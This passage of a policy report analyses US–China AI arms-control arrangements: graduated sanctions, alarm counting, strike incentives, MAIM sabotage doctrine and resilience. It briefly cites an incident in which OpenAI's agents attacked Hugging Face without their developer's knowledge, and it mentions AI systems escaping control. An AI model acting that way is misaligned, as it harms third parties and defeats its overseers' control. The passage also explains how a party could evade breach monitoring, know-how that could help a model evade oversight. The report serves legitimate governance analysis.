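The United States and China have no regulator above them, and each can veto a Security Council resolution, so they would have to carry out most responses themselves. As the EU does in its requests, they could ask precise questions with a deadline and a penalty for misleading answers. As with snapback, they could decide in advance what happens when they cannot agree. For example, permission to rent chips could lapse every year unless both governments renewed it, so neither would have to announce a sanction after a serious breach. Short suspensions after lesser breaches should instead end automatically.

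### A series of small breaches

Graduated responses may encourage a state to break the rules a little at a time. Suppose a state at the agreed limit on chips adds another 5% of that limit each quarter. No single increase seems to justify more than a request for an explanation, but after two years the state is 40% over the limit. Starting in 2019, Iran abandoned its nuclear limits in announced steps, each a small change from the one before. It justified these steps by the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal.

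The obvious remedy is to add the breaches together. The parties can measure the total excess since the agreement began instead of the latest increase. They can also count alarms, which makes weak evidence much stronger. With a 25% chance of detection each month and independent alarms, the chances are:

| | Alarm in one month | Three or more alarms in a year |
|---|---|---|
| **A breach every month** | 25% | 61% |
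| **No breach, 5% false alarms** | 5% | 2% |
| **No breach, 10% false alarms** | 10% | 11% |

With 10% false alarms, no penalty worked when it followed every alarm. If the parties impose the penalty only after three alarms in a year, a party that breaches every month is 5.5 times as likely to face it as a compliant party, well above the required 3.5. With *G* at 10 and *b* at 4 per month, a penalty of about 313 would deter even a planned breach in a single month, and a compliant party would accept a penalty of up to about 433.

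If the rule acts only on the third alarm in a year, a cheat can break the limit until it has set off two alarms and then comply until the year ends. The response therefore has to escalate before the third alarm. The first could lead to a question and the second to a month of extra inspections, which would make another breach easier to detect. This is close to what Ostrom observed, and van Klingeren and Buskens define graduated sanctions by the offender's history of violations. A system that treats every small breach as the first would be much easier to exploit.

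The parties should remove from the count any alarm that an inquiry has traced to an innocent cause, since a faulty sensor can raise the same false alarm every month. Old breaches should expire after a few years of good behaviour, or a state with a long record would have little to gain from improving. The count should also combine breaches from every site and company that a government controls. Otherwise the government could spread its breaches across several organisations and receive only a first warning for each.

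Escalating responses by the number of breaches doesn't help when a single breach does most of the damage. A state could shut down a rival's power grid by running a forbidden agent once, or copy a stolen model before anyone starts to inquire. The agreement should list a few such breaches that lead directly to suspended benefits or wider sanctions once the evidence is strong enough. The list has to be short and specific, because otherwise a government that wanted to skip the early steps could describe almost any incident as grave.

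## When the arrangement keeps competition stable

Graduated responses take time, and a government may think it has no time if it believes its rival is about to gain an unbeatable lead. It may attack without first asking questions or requesting inspections, or it may rush its own systems into use. Several conditions make this less likely, and by late 2026 the United States and China had met only some of them.

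### Stability and predictability

In 1961 Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin called a balance between armed rivals stable if neither had a good reason to start a war, and if accidents, false alarms or new technology were unlikely to give either side such a reason. For AI deployment, stability means that neither side gains by rushing or striking first, and that no false alarm would lead either to do so.

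Predictability means that each side can foresee how the other will respond. A predictable relationship can still be unstable. If two countries announced that they would bomb any undeclared data centre within an hour of finding it, each would know what to expect, but one misread satellite photograph could start a war. A less predictable relationship can also be stable. A government might not know whether its rival will respond to an undeclared site by asking a question or by suspending chip rentals, but the relationship is stable as long as neither response makes an attack worthwhile.

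A simple calculation shows when a strike becomes tempting. Suppose a government suspects that its rival is about to gain a decisive lead, meaning an advantage that nobody else can undo. Let *r* be the chance that the suspicion is right, *H* the harm the lead would do, *e* the chance that a strike would prevent it, and *C* the cost of striking, including retaliation. Striking looks better than waiting if

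*r* > *C* / (*eH*).

With *H* at 100, *C* at 20 and *e* at 50%, the government would have to be more than 40% sure of a breach to justify an attack. The alarm in the earlier example, which left a 27% chance of a breach, would not be enough. But if the government put *H* at 200, the threshold would fall to 20%, and the same alarm would seem to justify an attack even though it would probably be false. The rival can do the same calculation, and if it expects an attack, it has a reason to strike first.

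### Enough time to respond

A response prevents harm only if it finishes before the breach yields an advantage that nobody can undo:

detection time + decision time + response time < time to an irreversible advantage.

The table applies this condition to three breaches. Huawei took 20 months to get the first building at Horinger running, and a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy over a link of 10 gigabits a second. The other figures are invented:

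| | Undeclared data centre | Forbidden model on declared chips | Model copied to an unmonitored site |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | 6 months | 10 days | 1 day |
| **Decision** | 3 months | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Response** | 4 months | 20 days | 20 days |
| **Total** | 13 months | 40 days | 31 days |
| **Time to an irreversible advantage** | 20 months | 30 days | 13 minutes |

When a build-up is slow, the monitoring party can miss it for months and still respond in time. Since the decision and response take seven months, the monitoring party has 13 months to notice the site. If it has a 10% chance of doing so each month, it has a 75% chance of noticing in time. Cutting three months from the decision and response would raise this to 81%, while doubling the monthly chance of detection would raise it to about 95%.

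No government can complete an inquiry in 13 minutes, but the parties can gain time by making copying slower. Even in the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues calculated for their gateway, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take more than two days. The parties can also place the tripwire earlier, such as at the start of a training run, or make the first response automatic. Because nobody will have had time to rule out a false alarm, that response should be easy to reverse, like cutting a building's outside connections for a day.

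A copied model also gives its new owner little advantage without chips to run it on. For a deployment that needs thousands of chips, the hardware may still provide months of warning, but a single cyberattack may need only a few chips.

In late 2026 the United States and China partly met the timing condition for slow build-ups but did not meet it for fast breaches. Satellite images showed Horinger under construction long before it opened, but the two governments had published no procedure for asking about such a site. As for fast breaches, OpenAI had needed about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and neither government had announced that the incident channel was working.

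### When the leader expects to win

Daley thinks rivals are most likely to accept monitoring when neither can be sure that a temporary lead will last. If a large lead brings permanent dominance, advance warning mainly helps the side that is behind, and the leader has no reason to provide it.

Suppose avoiding surprises is worth 10 to the leading state and lasting dominance is worth 200. Monitoring would give the rival enough warning to catch up in one case out of five. If the leader puts the chance that its lead would be decisive at 10%, its expected loss from monitoring is 4 (a fifth of 10% of 200), less than the 10 it gains. At 50%, the expected loss is 20, and the leader refuses monitoring. The agreement fails once the leader puts the chance above 25%, even if inspections reveal no military secrets.

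The same belief makes war more attractive to both sides. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine why a state might be tempted to fight, either to secure the advantages of advanced AI for itself or to deny them to a rival.

Researchers disagree about whether such a lead is possible. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think it is, most likely through "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. A country that started it first could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. It might reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and use it to design weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence.

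In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon expects that even a much richer and better-armed country could not safely invade a nuclear power. To disarm a nuclear rival, a country would have to destroy or block nearly all the rival's weapons at the first attempt, using a plan it could never fully test. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect systems from networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. The attacker would also have to manufacture any newly designed weapons and train its forces to use them. Fearon worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

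His argument is strong against the claim that one country could conquer another, but leaders might still fear losing their economic position or their control of information at home. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than how close the technology is. A government that expects a rival to build a decisive weapon might attack to stop it, even if the weapon would never have worked.

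A series of exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that such beliefs can also weaken safeguards inside a government. Participants were asked to recommend an American response to the sudden appearance of an AI system with broadly human-level abilities. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the procedures through which officials would normally discover a false alarm. The participants were playing a game, and people might act differently in a real crisis.

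Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes an American dispute in December 2026 over whether fully automated AI research, which isn't yet possible but may be near, would bring a decisive lead or gradual gains. Anthropic and many supporters of strict technology controls argue that the United States has only a short time to use its advantage in compute. Rhodium Group adds that, if their view of the danger is right, the United States can safely slow its own development only if it slows China's too. The chip executive Jensen Huang and other technology figures regard self-improving AI as a normal step, and argue that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to become self-reliant.

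The outcome of this dispute will affect the size of the American lead. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement of the chip controls would raise the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027 from 6 to 12. If Washington instead made deals that let Chinese firms rent compute from large American cloud companies, the ratio would fall from a peak of 7 in 2027 to between 3 and 5 by 2030. A larger gap could give American leaders more reason to expect a lasting lead and Chinese leaders more reason to fear one. Strict controls might therefore make China more interested in monitoring and the United States less so.

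### Sabotage in place of an agreement

Without an agreement, each side could threaten to wreck any AI project that seemed likely to give the other a decisive lead. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy like this, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

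MAIM relies on both countries' AI projects being visible and easy to damage. Each side spies on the other's projects and makes clear which kinds of work it would not tolerate, above all an intelligence recursion. If the rival goes ahead anyway, the response escalates. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a sequence of covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks. Covert sabotage could degrade a training run, and a physical attack could destroy a data centre. Because each side expects to lose any project aimed at dominance, neither should start one.

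Its supporters also suggest ways to make the threat less dangerous. States would explain their escalation steps to each other in advance. They would build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that they seemed to be preparing a bid for dominance. They would also let each other see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one.

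Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence point by point. Hendrycks and Khoja have answered most of their objections:

| | Nuclear deterrence | Objection to MAIM | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red line** | A missile launch is unmistakable | AI progresses gradually, so no single step is clearly too far | Fully automated AI research is a clear enough line, and vague lines can also deter |
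| **Visibility** | The target can see missiles coming | Developers may hide their work or spread it over many sites | Advanced AI needs huge data centres, and security at most laboratories is lax |
| **Attribution** | The victim knows who fired | An AI attack can imitate another country's methods | A developer fears losing its project whoever sabotages it |
| **Effect of an attack** | Almost certain devastation | The developer can rebuild or move the work elsewhere | Protecting a project would take time and money away from the race |

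The reply on attribution is convincing about the threat to a project but less convincing about what happens afterwards. If a training run fails and nobody admits responsibility, the victim may retaliate against the wrong country or mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage.

Under American policy, the United States might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this policy as proof that a vague red line can work, since nobody has brought down the American power grid. Wildeford and Delaney cite it as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American laboratory. If both are right, a vague threat can deter, but this one may also deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

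### Striking at the wrong project

A rival may not be able to see the event that is supposed to trigger sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and wrongly conclude that it is racing towards superintelligence. China is preparing a national cloud service, but the United States sabotages the project and China retaliates.

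A government can also make the opposite mistake and miss a rival's better algorithm if it only counts chips and data centres. This happened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had needed far less money and infrastructure than comparable American models. Senior American officials said it had surprised them. More spying could reduce both kinds of error, but the target can't easily tell whether a spy wants to check on a project or steal it. A government that fears it has missed something may also attack on weaker evidence.

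Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself, and that states would consider sabotage whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. Agreed escalation steps and better visibility should make mistakes less likely. Their point about the cause is fair, but a doctrine can still affect what officials do after an alarm. Officials who have spent years preparing to sabotage a suspicious project may resort to sabotage before asking any questions.

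Whether a response comes in time also depends on how fast an intelligence recursion happens. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. The procedure in the Iran nuclear deal needed 65 days from a complaint to the return of sanctions, even without extensions. If a recursion took six months, a similar procedure would leave almost four months to detect it. If it took six weeks, the response would come too late even if the monitoring party noticed on the first day, and covert sabotage might be the only action fast enough.

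RAND researchers, including Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised further objections in 2025. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, a point Mazarr repeats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, since a country loses about as much by stopping a project voluntarily as by having it sabotaged. They expected each side to watch the other with near paranoia, creating "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful if it slowed a determined rival or pushed it towards less risky methods.

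*Against racing to AGI* adds that MAIM could become more dangerous over time. If AI projects become well protected against hackers and saboteurs, missiles will be the only threat left. A country would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

By itself, MAIM handles false alarms badly, because its responses begin with some kind of attack and rely on intelligence the other side can't check. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that its more stable forms include verification and enforcement, and they hope the threat of sabotage will push states towards both. With those additions, MAIM would look much like the monitoring, inquiries and graduated responses under an agreement. The remaining disagreement is whether rivals would accept these measures without first threatening each other's laboratories.

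### Projects that can survive an attack

Most of the RAND proposals take the opposite approach to MAIM and try to make attacks pointless. Under Mazarr's version, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would improve their intelligence on each other's progress. The United States would keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind and, above all, would protect its AI industry and other infrastructure well enough to withstand an attack and retaliate. He argues that this is closer than MAIM to what kept the nuclear peace, since neither superpower could destroy the other's ability to strike back.

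In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to prioritise surviving the arrival of human-level AI over winning the race to it. Their strategy would make the AI industry more resilient and develop defences against new military uses of AI, without limiting the pace of progress.

Resilience can help by making an attack less likely to succeed. In the earlier calculation, a government that put the harm from a rival's lead at 200 needed to be only 20% sure before it attacked. If better protection halved the attack's chance of success, from 50% to 25%, the government would again need to be 40% sure, and an alarm that made it 27% sure would no longer justify a strike. But Mueller notes that a country must pay for most of this protection in advance, and that an attacker can choose whatever remains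 exposed.

Some protective measures also make monitoring harder. Mazarr's measures include hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, which would make an undeclared deployment harder to find. A rival might then conclude that the state was using the hidden sites to prepare a bid for dominance. Two states that want both resilience and monitoring could agree to fortify declared data centres and not to conceal new ones. Backup power, strong walls and good computer security would not make the declared sites harder to count.

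The case for resilience depends partly on slow progress. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no country gains total dominance all at once. If he is wrong, a country that can survive an attack may still be unable to stop a rival from taking a decisive lead. MAIM is designed for that case, although it makes a mistaken attack much more likely.

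Contributors to the 2025 volume also disagree about how the pace of progress affects stability. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues that fast competition makes companies and countries neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument for openness holds at any pace, but the timing condition favours Brundage's view of speed, because faster progress leaves every government less time to detect a breach and respond.

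### An interest in avoiding surprise

An agreement to exchange warnings requires both sides to want fewer surprises. RAND's formal models suggest why they might. In RAND's game-theoretic model of the race to human-level AI, each country weighs the perceived benefit of moving first against the perceived risks of going faster. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that build up and threaten everyone, such as misuse and systems that escape control. These risks could create conditions for cooperation, because even the winner of the race may suffer from them.

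The United States and China partly met this condition in late 2026. In September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the two presidents' agenda. Later that month, the two countries agreed to create an incident channel. MacCarthy and Schonander list dangers that both governments could treat as technical problems, such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and AI errors that damage critical infrastructure.

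The talks on AI between American and Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 are a reason for caution. The United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. It is also easier to agree that accidents are dangerous than to warn a rival about a new capability, and the two governments have publicly committed only to communicating about incidents.

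Neither the American nor the Chinese government showed much sign in late 2026 of preparing to attack the other's AI industry. Mazarr finds that American officials expect to stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Mueller suggests that China might even let the United States go first and then copy its results, which would make spying more useful than sabotage. These are outsiders' readings of private plans, and a sudden American breakthrough could change them.

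Predictability was worse, and a Chinese official would have little basis for predicting Washington's response to an AI incident. The United States released its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen summit. According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. The day after the summit, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the new controls, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington to test the improved relations. Rhodium Group expects a muddled American policy between strict controls and deals with China.

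### Control over companies

A government can't reliably promise that its companies will respect a limit if it can't see what they are running or make them stop. The American government has shown that it can restrict a model quickly. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic stopped offering Fable 5 to the public after the government ordered it in June to limit foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Hugging Face attack showed that internal use is harder to control, because the developer did not know what its own agents were doing.

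Controls on chip suppliers have also been uneven. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of the chip intermediary Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the department's export-control bureau. The department did not put Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia on its trade blacklist until 23 November, after the affair had become a scandal.

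China's leading AI companies have close ties to the state, and AI Frontiers notes that the government can require their help at any time. This gives Beijing stronger formal control, but officials may still not know about every dangerous deployment. That control also makes Beijing's denials less believable, since a foreign government may assume that a Chinese company acted on orders.

So the condition was only partly met on the American side, and outsiders couldn't tell how far China met it.

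### Third countries and openly released models

Each additional party adds more relationships in which something can go wrong. If two countries monitor each other and each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about the other in a given quarter, there is about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. If five countries all monitor one another, there are 20 chances for a false alarm, and the probability of at least one rises to 64%. Having more parties also means that an anonymous attack has more possible sources.

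A country that is far behind may be especially dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it saw no hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. An agreement between the United States and China would do little to reassure Russia unless it also limited what the two countries could do with their advantage.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose in the 2025 volume that a small group of leading states and companies could act as an "AI cartel". Its members would agree on standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, such as separate hardware or watermarks that others can check. Companies would have a reason to join, because governments might pay more for approved systems and shut other suppliers out of valuable markets. Only a few parties would have to negotiate, and trade would extend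 the rules to others. But the group would still have to detect members who sold civilian systems to an army.

In late 2026 there were few enough leading powers for a two-country agreement, but the supply of computing capacity was more widely spread. Daley warns that a real agreement would need other states that host chips and cloud services. The new American rule tightened licensing for five countries with a high risk of chip diversion, mostly in Southeast Asia. Their governments could help enforce a limit or quietly profit from evading it, but the published US–China understandings give them no role.

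Openly released models are harder to limit because no government can recall the copies. Their release creates an irreversible advantage effectively at once, so any response comes too late. A useful limit has to apply before release, for example by requiring the developer to test the model for dangerous abilities first.

Open models can also make competition more stable. Rivals can test them, which reduces the uncertainty that worries Kreps. If such models spread new abilities quickly, they make a lasting lead less likely. However, these benefits do not extend to systems that a company or government keeps for itself. Open models also give criminals the same access as researchers.

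The United States and China did not meet this condition in 2026 for any limit on who may run a model. Nearly all of China's models were open, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to treat pressure to change this as an attempt to weaken its industry. American policy also favoured open models: the AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised their "geostrategic value", and the government placed no restrictions on them. The two countries could still restrict how their own armed forces use open models, or agree on tests before the release of especially dangerous ones.

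### Rules that keep up with the technology

A limit that works when the parties sign it may no longer work two years later. Suppose they must declare any AI deployment on more than 10,000 chips, and better software halves the number of chips needed for the same work every year. After two years, 2,500 chips could do what 10,000 did before, so a party could run the kind of deployment the others feared without having to declare it. Daley therefore wants the indicators that monitors watch to change with the technology.

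Frequent revision is also risky because a country that has just gained an advantage may try to rewrite the rule in its favour. The parties could schedule a review every six months and agree in advance on what happens if one fails. In the example, the threshold could halve each year unless both sides voted to keep it, so the side that benefits from an outdated threshold could not preserve it by refusing to negotiate. An emergency review would be useful after an unexpected breakthrough such as DeepSeek's, but the old rule should stay in force until the review ends.

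By early December 2026 the United States and China had published no such procedure, nor any numerical limit on AI deployment for it to revise. Their planned dialogue could take on part of this task. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest using it for regular updates, perhaps with a commitment to make contact between meetings if something extraordinary happens. They want the dialogue to be nonbinding, so officials could use it to compare changes in the technology but would need a separate negotiation to change a threshold.
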